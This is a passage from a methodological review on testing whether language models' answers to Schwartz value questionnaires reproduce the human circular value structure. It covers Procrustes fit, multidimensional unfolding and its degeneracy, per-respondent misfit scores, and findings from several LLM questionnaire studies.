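| Change to the model's map | r | c | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring values swapped | .96 | .99 | .90 |
| Universalism moved to the opposite side | .82 | .94 | .60 |

The first change is common in human samples. The second contradicts the theory, because universalism now sits at the same point as a self-enhancement value (power, in the original order of the values), yet c falls only from .99 to .94. The rank correlation changes the most. If one axis runs through universalism's correct position, its congruence is .63 and the other axis's is 1.00.

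A study should report how far each value is from its human position, as well as the overall score. Pellert and colleagues do this in a plot, with a line joining each value's two positions. For example, the two positions nearly coincide for the security values, while stimulation is closer to hedonism in the embedding map than in the human one.

These distances can mislead, because Procrustes rotation spreads one large error over all the points. In the example with universalism on the wrong side of the circle, which has a radius of 1, the fitted map puts universalism 1.67 from its human position. The other nine values also appear to have moved, by 0.10 to 0.33, although only universalism was moved, because the rotation shifted and shrank the whole map to compensate.

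The researcher can solve this by leaving out each value in turn and fitting the rest. Without universalism, the other nine values match perfectly and r rises from .82 to 1. The researcher can then apply the same shift, rotation and resizing to universalism and measure how far it lands from its human position. If the fit changes little whichever value is left out, the disagreement is spread across the map.

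The 49 group maps also help interpret the displacements of single values. A displacement of 0.3 means something different for humility, which the questionnaire measures poorly, than for benevolence. Comparing each value's displacement in the model's map with its displacements in the human group maps shows which of the model's displacements are unusual.

Zheng and colleagues look for local problems by calculating the rank correlation separately within each region of the value circle. They leave out regions with fewer than eight statements, where the result would be unstable. The same model often agreed with people in one region and showed weak or negative agreement in another. This method works with 140 statements but not with 19 values, where a region may contain only three or four points. It also can't detect a whole region that has moved to the wrong side of the map, since the distances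 inside it would be unchanged.

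## Unfolding: respondents and values in one map

The maps so far have shown only values. MDS uses the correlations between values across all respondents, so its map can't show where any one person or persona stands. Unfolding also places each respondent on the map, closest to the values they rate highest.

### Coombs's line

The psychologist Clyde Coombs published the idea in 1950. He assumed that each person has an ideal point and likes things less the further they are from it. The University of Michigan's *ABCD Animation* uses his early example of sugar in coffee. Someone whose ideal is two teaspoons likes a cup less the more its sugar differs from that amount, in either direction.

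Suppose four items lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 2, C at 5 and D at 9. A respondent at 3 is 1 away from B, 2 from C, 3 from A and 6 from D, and so prefers them in the order B, C, A, D. A respondent at 8 prefers D, C, B, A.

The name comes from Coombs, who pictured folding the line at a respondent's position so that the items fall in that respondent's order of preference. A researcher starts with one folded line per respondent and has to unfold them to recover the original line.

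A respondent's order can change only at the midpoint between two items. The six midpoints are at 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7, and they cut the line into seven stretches:

| Respondent's position | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 to 2.5 | B, A, C, D |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | B, C, A, D |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | C, B, A, D |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | C, B, D, A |
| 5.5 to 7 | C, D, B, A |
| Above 7 | D, C, B, A |

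Four items have 24 possible orders, so 17 can't occur. Nobody can rank B last, for example, because A or D is always further away. The data can therefore refute the model. If ten respondents ranked the items at random, the chance that some line would fit all ten rankings is at most about 1 in 9,000, even if the researcher can choose the order of the items along the line.

The rankings by themselves also contain some information about distances, as Coombs showed (Busing, 2010, *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*). The order C, B, A, D is possible only if the midpoint of B and C comes before the midpoint of A and D, which requires A and B to be closer together than C and D. If they were further apart, that stretch of the line would produce B, C, D, A instead.

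### From a line to a plane

Bennett and Hays extended the model to several dimensions in 1960. Their example was hobbies, each with a position on several attributes, and each person preferred the hobbies closest to an ideal one. For values, the theory calls for a plane, and the program looks for the points that minimize this sum:

S = Σₚ Σᵥ (δₚᵥ − b·dₚᵥ)²

Here p is a respondent and v is a value. The dissimilarity δₚᵥ comes from the respondent's rating, and dₚᵥ is the distance between their points on the map. The positive number b only sets the size of the map. Programs minimize the sum by majorization, as in MDS, and report a standardized version of it as Stress.

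A plane allows more orders than a line, but with ten values it still allows at most 916 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, or about 1 in 4,000. Real ratings contain ties and noise, so researchers look for an approximate fit.

*Age and Personal Values* (Borg, Hertel and Hermann, 2017) shows what a map gains by including respondents. It compares an unfolding map of 3,660 Europeans under 21 with one of 9,973 over 65. The values formed similar circles in both maps, but the older respondents were closer to tradition, conformity and security, and further from stimulation and hedonism. MDS maps of the same two groups would show the similar circles but not this difference between the respondents.

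The same comparison would work for people and a model's personas. Separate maps allow the two groups to have different value structures. Putting everyone in one table forces them to share a single arrangement of the values, so it makes sense only after separate maps have turned out similar.

The Stress values in these studies look high by MDS standards. For the two age groups, Stress was .163 and .165 with unfolding but .064 and .024 with MDS, because unfolding has to reproduce every person's ratings, while MDS has to reproduce only 45 correlations.

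### The distances that are missing

The input to unfolding is a rectangular table with a row for each respondent and a column for each value. Each number relates a respondent to a value. The table doesn't give distances between values or between respondents.

Borg and Bardi's smallest sample had 69 students and ten values, which makes 690 dissimilarities between students and values. A complete table for those 79 points would have 3,081. The missing ones are the 2,346 between students and the 45 between values, and MDS uses those 45.

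The program has to infer the missing distances. It places two values close together if each respondent is about as far from one as from the other, but this works only if the respondents are well scattered. If a model gives identical answers in every run, all its runs share one point. Each value then has a fixed distance from that point but can lie in any direction, so the values can be arranged in any order around it with a Stress of 0. Unfolding is riskier than MDS here because it can still produce a map with a perfect fit, whereas MDS has no correlations to map.

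Two distinct sets of answers are not much better, because any value can flip to the other side of the line through the two respondents without changing its distance from either.

Adding respondents helps less than it does in MDS, because each one adds ten numbers but also two coordinates to estimate. The program can also easily get stuck in a local minimum. Heiser and de Leeuw warn in *Metric Multidimensional Unfolding* (1979) that there are usually very many of these, and they pay considerable attention to calculating a good starting map. Trying many random starts is therefore even more important than in MDS.

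### Turning ratings into dissimilarities

A high rating has to become a short distance, so researchers subtract each rating from a constant, k. The natural choice for the PVQ is k = 6, which turns a rating of 6 ("very much like me") into 0 and a rating of 1 into 5.

A larger k also gives positive numbers in the right order, but it can ruin the map. With k = 60, ratings of 6 and 1 become 54 and 59, so the least important value should be only 9% further from the respondent than the most important one. The easiest way to make all the distances nearly equal is to put the values on a circle and all the respondents at its centre. Borg and Bardi point out that a very large k brings Stress to zero whatever the ratings.

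The next table shows how quickly this happens. In it, respondents choose ratings from 1 to 6 at random, and all of them sit at the centre of a circle of values. This map does not depend on the ratings, and the best map the program could find would have a Stress at least as low.

| k | Ratings of 6 and 1 become | Stress-1 with everyone at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 and 5 | .56 |
| 7 | 1 and 6 | .44 |
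| 60 | 54 and 59 | .03 |
| 600 | 594 and 599 | .003 |

On Kruskal's scale, a stress of .03 is between good and excellent. Even changing k from 6 to 7 makes a visible difference, so a study that uses ratio unfolding should report k.

### Circles that fit any data

Ordinal unfolding seems to avoid the problem, because k doesn't affect the order of the ratings. In one example, Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw subtract PVQ ratings from one more than the highest rating, which is harmless because they use only the order.

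But ordinal unfolding makes the problem worse, because it lets the program set k. The program can add any constant to all the dissimilarities, since this preserves their order. It can also shrink the differences between them to zero, because the disparities can stay equal as the dissimilarities increase, as long as they never decrease. Interval unfolding allows both changes too. All the disparities can then become equal, and a map with equal distances fits them perfectly. Busing calls such a map absolutely degenerate and proves that one exists if and only if the transformation allows an added constant.

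MDS has some protection against this because a two-dimensional map can't place more than three points at equal distances from one another. In unfolding, only the distances between respondents and values have to be equal for the problem to arise. This can happen when all the respondents share one point and all the values share another, or when the values form a ring with all the respondents at its center.

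The ring is the worse of the two for value research because it looks like the result that Schwartz's theory predicts. Busing gives an example from a survey in which beer drinkers rated nine breweries on 26 attributes. One method put all the breweries at the centre and the attributes on a circle around them. This solution had zero Stress, even though the circle contained no information about beer.

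Researchers took decades to understand the problem. In 1968, Edward Roskam also found items arranged around an ellipse, and suspected that distance was the wrong model for preferences. He and others had tried to prevent trivial maps by dividing the misfit by the variance of the distances, which makes Stress undefined (0/0) when the distances are all equal. De Leeuw proved in 1983 that this doesn't work, because a program can come arbitrarily close to a degenerate map without Stress rising. Heiser suspected that published maps looked sensible only because the programs had stopped too early.

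Busing, Groenen and Heiser, in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation* (2005), found a better measure. The numbers from 0 to 5 have the same variance as the numbers from 54 to 59, so the variance can't detect a large k. The coefficient of variation, υ, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it is much smaller for the second set. Their method minimizes:

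Stress^(2λ) × (1 + ω/υ²)

The part in brackets is the penalty, which grows without limit as the disparities become equal. The numbers λ and ω set its strength, and a smaller λ makes it stronger. The smacof package uses λ = 0.5 and ω = 1.

In the example with random ratings, k = 6 gives a penalty of 3.1 and a product of 1.8. With k = 60 the penalty is about 1,095 and the product is 33, so a program that minimizes the product would now avoid the k = 60 map, even though its Stress is lower. The choice of λ matters because if λ were 1, the lower Stress would exactly cancel the higher penalty, and the product would be 1 for every k.

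Busing's simulations support a λ of about 0.5. Weaker penalties allowed degenerate maps, while very strong ones forced the steps between ratings to be equal, which defeats the purpose of ordinal scaling. With error-free data and λ = 0.5, only 10% to 28% of random starts led to the correct map when all respondents shared a single transformation, compared with 95% to 99% when each respondent had a separate one.

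Separate transformations, which the software calls row-conditional, allow a rating of 4 to mean different things for different respondents. When Mair and colleagues fitted both versions to 100 people's rankings of six car features, stress fell from .297 with one shared transformation to .203 with separate ones. But the extra freedom also creates more ways for the fit to fail, because each respondent's ratings can be transformed into a different constant. All the values can then collapse into one point while the respondents lie anywhere.

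Ratio unfolding with k = 6 seems the safest choice for the PVQ. It allows no added constant, so the program can't make all the dissimilarities equal. It is also the default in smacof, and Mair and colleagues used it on the centred SVS ratings of 327 British students. Stress was .171 for the free map and .179 with the values forced onto a circle, so the constraint barely worsened the fit.

A stricter test applied ordinal unfolding to the PVQ40 ratings of 151 American adults. Fixing the ten values at evenly spaced positions in Schwartz's original order raised Stress from .208 to .274. Some of this increase probably comes from the even spacing.

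A study that uses ordinal unfolding needs to show that its map isn't degenerate. Roger Shepard suggested a simple index, the share of distances that clearly differ from one another, which is close to zero when all respondents crowd into the centre of a ring. *Solving degeneracy and stability in nonmetric unfolding* (van de Velden, de Beuckelaer and colleagues, 2013) proposes further measures, including some for how stable a map is. I would also shuffle each respondent's ratings among the values and unfold them again. If the shuffled ratings also produce a circle, the original map's circular shape is no evidence for the theory.

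### Raw or centred ratings

Centring is usual for MDS maps of values, but the choice is harder in unfolding. The two personas in the earlier centring example rated four values (6, 5, 5, 4) and (4, 3, 3, 2). With k = 6, their dissimilarities are (0, 1, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 3, 4), so the second persona should be further from every value than the first.

A flat circle cannot represent this, because a respondent inside it who moves away from one value moves closer to the values on the opposite side. A respondent can move away from all the values at once only by leaving the plane. Raw ratings therefore need a third dimension, in which respondents with low ratings are far above or below the circle. Centring the ratings makes the two personas identical, so two dimensions are enough.

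Borg and Bardi tested this on human data. In the sample of 69 students, the three-dimensional map of the raw ratings had a Stress of .137. The values lay almost in a single plane, which accounted for 97.4% of their variance, and formed a circle in nearly the predicted order. The students' distances from this plane correlated at −.84 with their mean ratings, so students who gave higher ratings tended to be closer to it.

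The other samples gave similar results, with correlations from −.76 to −.87. In each, the plane left at most 6% of the values' variance unexplained.

When Borg and Bardi unfolded the students' raw ratings in only two dimensions, the Stress of .170 passed a permutation test, but the value circle did not appear. Someone who did the same with a model's answers could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the human structure.

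If the values in a three-dimensional map lie in a plane, a respondent's distances to them are the same from a point above the plane as from its mirror image below. Two people with almost identical ratings can therefore land far apart, on opposite sides of the plane. Moving everyone to the same side hardly changes Stress, according to Borg and Bardi, and is worth doing before comparing respondents with one another.

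Being far from the plane also makes a respondent's distances more alike. Suppose a respondent in the plane is 0.5 units from one value and 1.5 from another. If the respondent moves 2 units straight up, the distances become 2.06 and 2.50, and the difference shrinks from 1.00 to 0.44. Under the model, people with low ratings should therefore distinguish less sharply between values. Some may not, and the map will fit those people badly.

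Borg and Bardi prefer raw ratings for unfolding because k = 6 then has a clear meaning. After centring, the researcher must choose a new constant, and a person who gave only low ratings can appear as close to the values as someone who gave only high ones. But the mean rating can dominate raw data. In their samples, the first principal component was almost the same as the mean rating and accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. To remove this component, Borg and colleagues centred the Mannheim survey ratings before unfolding them.

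The two methods agree well on the values. For the 69 students, the circles from the raw and centred ratings correlated at .964. A study of a language model could reasonably report both a three-dimensional map of the raw ratings and a two-dimensional map of the centred ones. If the personas have similar mean ratings, the third dimension has little to represent and the two maps should look similar.

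### Why unfolding implies the MDS map

Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, explain the value circle as the result of a compromise in which each person looks for a position among partly conflicting values and can't be close to all of them. They found the circle with both unfolding and MDS, even in ratings from an Estonian questionnaire whose values came from everyday language rather than Schwartz's theory.

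Borg and Bardi credit the same paper with showing that the unfolding model implies the MDS map. This follows because neighbouring values are at similar distances from every respondent, so their ratings rise and fall together. Huismans and van Schuur use the SVS items "comfortable life" and "pleasure" as an example. A respondent's ratings of the two tend to deviate from the items' averages in the same way, which produces a high correlation.

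A simplified case makes this exact. Suppose the values lie on a circle and the respondents are fairly close to its centre, evenly spread in all directions. If φ is the angle between a respondent's direction and a value, the distance between them is approximately:

d ≈ R − a·cos φ

R is the radius of the circle and a is the respondent's distance from the centre. Respondents give higher ratings to values closer to them, so the rating rises and falls with cos φ. Across respondents, two values separated by an angle θ then correlate at cos θ. For ten evenly spaced values, the correlation is .81 for neighbours, .31 for values two steps apart and −1 for opposites.

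Putting r = cos θ into the formula for dissimilarities gives:

√(2(1 − cos θ)) = 2 sin(θ/2)

This is the straight-line distance between two points separated by θ on a circle of radius 1, so MDS recovers the circle with no error. Real correlations are much weaker because people's ratings contain noise, but noise that affects all values equally doesn't change the order of the correlations.

The spacing of values on an MDS map depends on who the respondents are. Suppose a set of personas varies three times as much between openness and conservation as between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Hedonism, which lies halfway between openness and self-enhancement, would then correlate at .95 with a value in the middle of openness, compared with .71 if the respondents were evenly spread. The map would keep the values in the same order but bunch them towards openness and conservation. A model's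 map could therefore differ from the human one just because the researcher chose an unusual mix of personas. Unfolding both sets of answers would help show whether this had happened, since it also shows how the respondents are spread.

The implication doesn't hold in reverse. MDS can succeed where unfolding fails, because unfolding must also fit the average importance of each value, which correlations ignore. The first section's group A kept the same correlations after every benevolence rating fell by three points and every power rating rose by three. MDS puts benevolence and universalism at the same point before and after the change, because the two correlate perfectly. But half of the altered group rates universalism 5 and benevolence 3, so unfolding would have to place those respondents closer to universalism than to benevolence, which is impossible if the two values share a point.

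Correlations also hide differences between respondents. If half of a model's personas follow the value circle and the other half answer at random, with the same average and spread for each value, every correlation is half as large as it would be without the random answers. The order of the correlations stays the same, so the ordinal MDS map does not change, even though the circle describes only half of the personas.

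## Testing whether single respondents fit the value circle

Correlations compare people with one another. Two values correlate negatively when people who rate one above its group average rate the other below its own, however high or low those averages are. Schwartz's explanation of the circle concerns a single person, who can't easily pursue two conflicting goals and so shouldn't rate both highly. A map of correlations supports this only indirectly, because a group can produce a perfect circle even if no member's priorities fit it.

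Four invented people show how this can happen:

| | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Opposite values correlate at −1 and neighbours at 0, so MDS places the values at the corners of an exact square, in the right order. But all four people rate openness and conservation, which should conflict, above the other two values.

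Unfolding could not place any of them correctly on that square. From any point on a flat map, the squared distances to two opposite corners of a square add up to the same total as the squared distances to the other two. Openness and conservation are opposite corners, so no respondent can be closer to both of them than to either of the other two values.

### Profiles and moments

The first tests of the circle within individual adults came more than twenty years after Schwartz published the theory. In a 2017 paper, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz unfolded the centred ratings of five British, American and Iranian samples in two dimensions. In every sample the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

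This is better evidence for Schwartz's explanation than a map of correlations, since unfolding has to fit each person's ratings. However, the same people's ratings were used to position the values and to measure the fit, so the fit looks somewhat better than it would for new people.

A Stress of .20 also means little until the researcher has compared it with shuffled data, because even random ratings can produce a low Stress. Borg and Bardi turned centred ratings into dissimilarities by subtracting them from the highest rating, which is 6 on the PVQ. For a person with a mean rating of 4, this gives the same numbers as subtracting the raw ratings from 10. When random ratings from 1 to 6 are subtracted from 10, a map with everyone at the centre of the circle already has a Stress of only .25.

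A questionnaire measures what people generally care about, which may differ from what matters to them at a particular moment. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) calls the first value traits and the second value states. For example, people who often practise their religion tend to value tradition highly, but they don't value caring for those close to them any more than other people do. Yet while they are praying, caring becomes more important to them, perhaps because they are praying for their families.

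In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues measured value states by questioning 374 people on their phones seven times a day for a week. Each time, they reported what they had just been doing and which values mattered in it. They described 13,873 acts, about 37 per person. The values formed a circle when people had chosen the activity freely, but the ranking of the values by importance differed substantially from the ranking of value traits.

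In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) compare the structures of value traits and value states, each measured both between people and within a person. They used three partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. All four structures were stable over several weeks and matched Schwartz's value circle to some degree. They consider the within-person structure of states the most accurate test of the circle, which makes sense because people experience conflicts between values when they have to act.

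A persona's answers to the PVQ correspond most closely to one person's value traits. Measuring an equivalent of value states would require recording which values a model gives weight to across many tasks.

### A misfit score for each respondent

Unfolding gives every respondent a point, so a researcher can measure how well the map fits each one. Developmental psychologists use the alienation coefficient K for this. K is the same √(1 − c²) that some studies report when comparing two maps, with c calculated for a single respondent:

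c = Σδd/√(Σδ² Σd²)

The sums run over the values. δ is a value's dissimilarity for this respondent, and d is its distance from the respondent's point. K is 0 when the distances are exactly proportional to the dissimilarities, and a higher K means a less coherent profile.

*Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* (Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, 2022) calculated K for 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in 12 countries. The children were given 20 pictures of people acting on different values and sorted them by importance. The unfolding map had a Stress of .263, compared with an average of .336 for shuffled data. The children's profiles were most coherent at ages 9 and 10, and differences between countries accounted for only 3.3% of the variance in K.

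They then followed 629 Polish children over three yearly waves. Coherence rose in those who started at age 7 and fell in those who started at 10. The changes were small, and among those who started at 7 or 8, a child's K in one wave didn't predict their K in another. A single K may therefore be very noisy, which is a reason to repeat the questionnaire before calling a respondent incoherent.

Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, asked whether incoherent value profiles are less stable. They combined 13 longitudinal samples with 7,126 children and adolescents. They unfolded each sample's first wave twice, once estimating the positions of the values from the sample and once fixing them on Schwartz's theoretical circle. For comparison, they shuffled each participant's ratings among the values 500 times. The table shows four of the samples.

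| Sample | Stress, estimated positions | Lowest 5% of shuffles are below | Stress, theoretical circle | Lowest 5% of shuffles are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, ages 5–8 | .14 | .18 | .18 | .18 |
| Italy, ages 10–13 | .17 | .28 | .26 | .29 |
| Poland, ages 12–18 | .16 | .25 | .23 | .25 |
| Portugal, ages 6–14 | .34 | .41 | .40 | .42 |

Across all 13 samples, the maps with estimated positions averaged .07 below the 5% mark, but those with the theoretical circle averaged only .02 below it. The theoretical circle therefore described individual children only slightly better than it described shuffled ratings. In the youngest Polish sample, only the map with estimated positions did clearly better than chance, which contradicts Daniel and colleagues' conclusion that the theory describes these children better than that map does.

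Children with a higher K at the start did change more. Of 88 correlations between misfit and later change, 80 were positive and significant. The pooled correlations ranged from .29 to .40 when K measured misfit to the sample's own map, and from .15 to .20 for the theoretical circle. (The correlations use the 4,519 participants with complete data for two waves, or 4,034 for longer trends.)

Some of this link could come from careless answers. A child who answers at random in the first wave gets a high K and will also seem to change by the second wave, even if the child's values have not. The correlations were indeed higher for the difference between two waves than for trends over three or more, which depend less on the first set of answers.

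*Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler score that doesn't need a map. It compares each child's profile with ten ideal profiles, each of which gives one value a score of 1, its neighbours .81, and so on round the circle to −1 for the opposite value. The child's score is the highest of the ten rank correlations between their profile and the ideal ones.

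Among 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12, the median score was .60, close to the .61 of an earlier adult sample. But each score is the best of ten correlations, which makes any profile look fairly coherent, and the chance level cited in the study is .49. The study counts a score above .50 as a good fit, and 53% of the five-year-olds and 80% of the twelve-year-olds achieved this. Many random profiles would too, because the threshold is so close to the chance level.

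### Placing a model's personas among human values

Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that unfolds the answers of language models. Rozen and colleagues made a separate MDS map for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, which pools all the respondents within it. The following procedure is therefore a proposal:

1. Unfold the centred ratings of a large human sample, leaving out half of the people. Keep the positions of the values and the scale of the map.
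2. Give the model the same questionnaire, and convert its ratings in the same way.
3. Hold the values in place, and find the best position for each persona or run.
4. Calculate K for each one. Compare it with the K of the people left out in step 1, and with the K of several hundred shuffled versions of the same profile.

The value points should come from human ratings because the theoretical circle fitted real children so poorly. The coordinates from the 49-group study are convenient, but they come from correlations, which leave out the average importance of each value. Individual ratings are a better source. Anyone can download the European Social Survey's PVQ21 ratings, and Daniel and colleagues have published data that include the PVQ-RR ratings of 1,999 Polish adolescents.

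Fixing the positions of the values avoids the worst failures of unfolding, because the program can't move the values to improve the fit. It also keeps each persona's position independent of the others. Even if a model gives the same answers in every run, the researcher can place that single profile among the human values and calculate its K.

#### One persona by hand

Suppose the human map is a square with openness at (1, 0), self-enhancement at (0, 1), conservation at (−1, 0) and self-transcendence at (0, −1). A persona rates self-transcendence 6, openness and conservation 4, and self-enhancement 2. The mean rating is 4, and subtracting the centred ratings from 6 gives dissimilarities of 4 for self-transcendence, 6 for openness and conservation, and 8 for self-enhancement.

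Openness and conservation have the same rating, so the persona should be equally far from both, somewhere on the vertical axis. At the point (0, −t), it is 1 − t from self-transcendence, 1 + t from self-enhancement and √(1 + t²) from the other two. Putting these distances into the formula for c gives:

c = [(12 + 4t)/√(1 + t²) + 12]/(2√152)

This is largest when t = 4/12, which puts the persona a third of the way from the centre to self-transcendence. Multiplying the distances by 5.85, the best scale for this persona, gives numbers close to the dissimilarities:

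| Value | Rating | Dissimilarity | Distance | Distance × 5.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 6 | 1.05 | 6.2 |
| Conservation | 4 | 6 | 1.05 | 6.2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2 | 8 | 1.33 | 7.8 |

K is .03, so the profile fits the square almost perfectly. A point three units from the centre in the same direction would give the same K, because all its distances are three times as long. Using the scale of the human map for every persona excludes the farther point, although it can slightly change the best position.

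A second persona also rates self-transcendence 6, but rates conservation 2 and self-enhancement 4. Its highest and lowest ratings belong to neighbouring values, so even the best position has a K of .16. Four of the 12 ways to distribute these four ratings put the 6 opposite the 2 and fit as well as the first persona's profile. A shuffled profile therefore has a one in three chance of fitting equally well, which is too high for a useful test, so a real study needs all ten or 19 values.

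The example also shows that K is unfairly low when a persona's ratings vary little. If a persona rated everything 4, all its dissimilarities would be 6 and the centre of the square would fit them exactly, so its K would be 0 even though it has no priorities. Halving the differences between a persona's ratings also roughly halves its K. A model that gives bland answers could therefore seem more coherent than people. Comparing each persona with shuffled versions of its own profile prevents this, because shuffling keeps the same set of ratings.

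A persona might fit better than its shuffled versions just because it ranks benevolence high and power low, as most people do. A second shuffle can check this by exchanging each value's ratings among the personas, which preserves the average importance of every value. If the real personas still have a lower K than the mixed profiles, their profiles are coherent beyond the ranking they share.

#### What a pooled map can hide

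The procedure would detect a few coherent personas among many incoherent ones. Suppose 60 of 300 personas follow the circle and the other 240 answer at random, with the same mean and spread for each value. An ordinal MDS map could still show a circle, since the random answers weaken the correlations without changing their expected order. In the individual test, about 72 personas would fit the circle better than 95% of their shuffled versions, assuming all 60 coherent personas do and about 12 of the others do by chance.

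Testing each respondent separately would also show when a model lacks variety. A model trained to be a considerate assistant might give every persona high ratings for benevolence and universalism, whatever the prompt says. Each profile could fit the human map well, with all the points crowded into one sector. The remaining differences between personas might then be mostly noise, and a map of the correlations would show no circle. Someone who saw only that map would conclude that the model had not learned how values fit together, when the problem is that it can't portray different people.

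With value anchoring, the positions provide a further check. A persona prompted to value tradition should land near tradition. If it has a low K but lands near self-direction, its answers are coherent but the model has not adopted the persona.

A persona with a high K can still resemble real people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types by their scores on the ten values. The rarest type, about 10.5% of respondents, combines high stimulation and self-direction with high power, although power is nearly opposite self-direction on the circle (four steps away, out of a maximum of five). A set of personas modelled on the general population should include some with this combination. If every persona had a lower K than most humans, the model would probably be following a stereotype of how values go together.

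## What questionnaire studies of language models found

Most studies comparing the value structures of models and people have pooled many respondents instead of testing each one separately. In one study, models matched the human map with a Procrustes correlation of up to .95, while in another the best model reached only .37. Much of this gap arises because the studies differed in what they used as a respondent.

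### Two early studies

In 2023, Fischer and colleagues tested the structure of values in text that ChatGPT wrote rather than in questionnaire answers. Their map, described in an earlier section, matched the theoretical circle well on one axis and poorly on the other. Their main aim was to check whether the text would keep to the requested value, and it mostly did. When the prompt was a questionnaire item, about 42% of the value words in the reply belonged to the requested value, compared with 10% expected by chance.

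The map depends heavily on the other 58%, the words for values that the prompt didn't ask about. The word list is a problem here because it counts "society" and "social" as universalism words, and these were among the most common words in the texts. A text about public safety or obeying rules is likely to mention society, which would make universalism correlate with security and conformity. This may be why universalism landed next to those two values instead of near benevolence. If so, its position is due to the word list and is weak evidence about the model.

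In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values for Mental Health Integration*, Hadar-Shoval, Elyoseph and colleagues (2024) mainly tested value priorities. In August 2023 they gave the PVQ-RR ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model how well every portrait matched the personality its creators wanted it to have. Compared with the median of the 49 human groups, all four models rated universalism higher and achievement, face and power lower.

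The study published the correlations among the ten values across all 40 runs and described the strong ones as similar to Schwartz's model, but it didn't map the values or test whether they formed a circle. Some of the strong correlations do fit the model, such as .78 between stimulation and hedonism. But self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours in the model, correlate at −.47, and achievement and benevolence, which are almost opposite, correlate at .26.

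Averaging their correlations by distance around the circle gives a more favourable picture:

| Steps round the circle | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | .15 |
| 2 | −.08 |
| 3 | −.10 |
| 4 | −.16 |
| 5 (opposites) | −.37 |

The averages fall at every step, as the theory predicts. However, the 40 runs come from only four models, whose profiles differed enough for a statistical procedure to tell them apart. Most of the correlations therefore probably reflect differences between the four models. With four independent cases, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .58, so this table is weak evidence for or against a circular structure of values.

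### Six models and five prompts

Rozen and colleagues ran the most direct test of structure. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model answered under a basic prompt with no persona and under the four kinds of persona described earlier. They ran each prompt 300 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

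The researchers rotated the map from each combination of model, prompt and temperature to align it with the human map from the 49 groups, then added up the squared distances between matching points.

That sum is hard to interpret without the size of the maps, which the main text doesn't give, but readers can work it out from the published correlations. For value anchoring, the paper reports squared differences of .10 to .23 and correlations with the human map of .87 to .95. These ranges agree, to within rounding, if the squared difference is the standardized one, 1 − r². The conversions in the next table assume this.

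| Prompt | Squared difference, range | Squared difference, median | Procrustes correlation, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | .42–.92 | .69 | .28–.76 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | .15–.75 | .42 | .50–.92 |
| Title and surname | .12–.71 | .38 | .54–.94 |
| Character sketch | .22–.58 | .35 | .65–.88 |
| Value anchoring | .10–.23 | .14 | .87–.95 |

Value anchoring gave the best map in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. The two exceptions were both at temperature 0.7, where the character sketches did equally well for GPT-4 (both .22) and the prompt with an age, gender, job and hobby did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B (.15, compared with .17 for anchoring). Anchoring also gave the best map when Rozen and colleagues asked the two Llama models the questions one after another.

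The basic prompt did much worse. Going by Borg and Mair's simulations, two random maps of 19 points should have an average Procrustes correlation of about .3. GPT-4 scored .28 and .35 at the two temperatures, and Gemini scored .36 at temperature 0, so these three maps do not clearly resemble the human one.

Even the middling scores need careful interpretation. If a model gave only two different sets of answers, all its values would fall on two points, but the map would still score about .64 if those points divided the human circle into the right halves. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than this, scoring .62 with the basic prompt at temperature 0.

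#### Good rankings with poor maps

The rank correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages was above .8 for many combinations of model and prompt. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked obeying rules first (16th among people) and caring for close others 18th (first among people).

Gemini's results at temperature 0 show how much the conclusions from rankings and maps can differ. The figures below use the rankings Rozen and colleagues published for each value.

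| Prompt for Gemini 1.0 Pro | Rank correlation with human priorities | Squared difference from human map |
|---|---|---|
| Title and surname | .84 | .71 |
| Value anchoring | .79 | .11 |

Gemini's ranking of the values was slightly closer to people's with surnames than with anchoring, but its map was far worse, so comparing the rankings alone would have favored the surnames.

The rankings also point to a possible weakness in one of the better maps. When GPT-4 answered under surnames at temperature 0, six values had exactly the same average, .66 above the overall mean, probably because GPT-4 gave all six the top rating for nearly every name. The corresponding map has a squared difference of .32, or a Procrustes correlation of .82, but the positions of those six values may depend on the few names that got different answers.

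### Does value anchoring guarantee a circle?

The anchoring result is the strongest evidence that models can reproduce the human value structure, but that evidence would be weaker if the method would have produced a circle anyway.

Suppose each value has an angle on the circle, and a persona anchored at angle a gives value i a score of cos(θᵢ − a). The anchored value gets 1, the opposite value gets −1, and the rest fall in between. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, every value has an average score of 0 and a variance of ½. The covariance of two values is the average of the product of their scores:

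cos(θᵢ − a) cos(θⱼ − a) = ½ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ½ cos(θᵢ + θⱼ − 2a)

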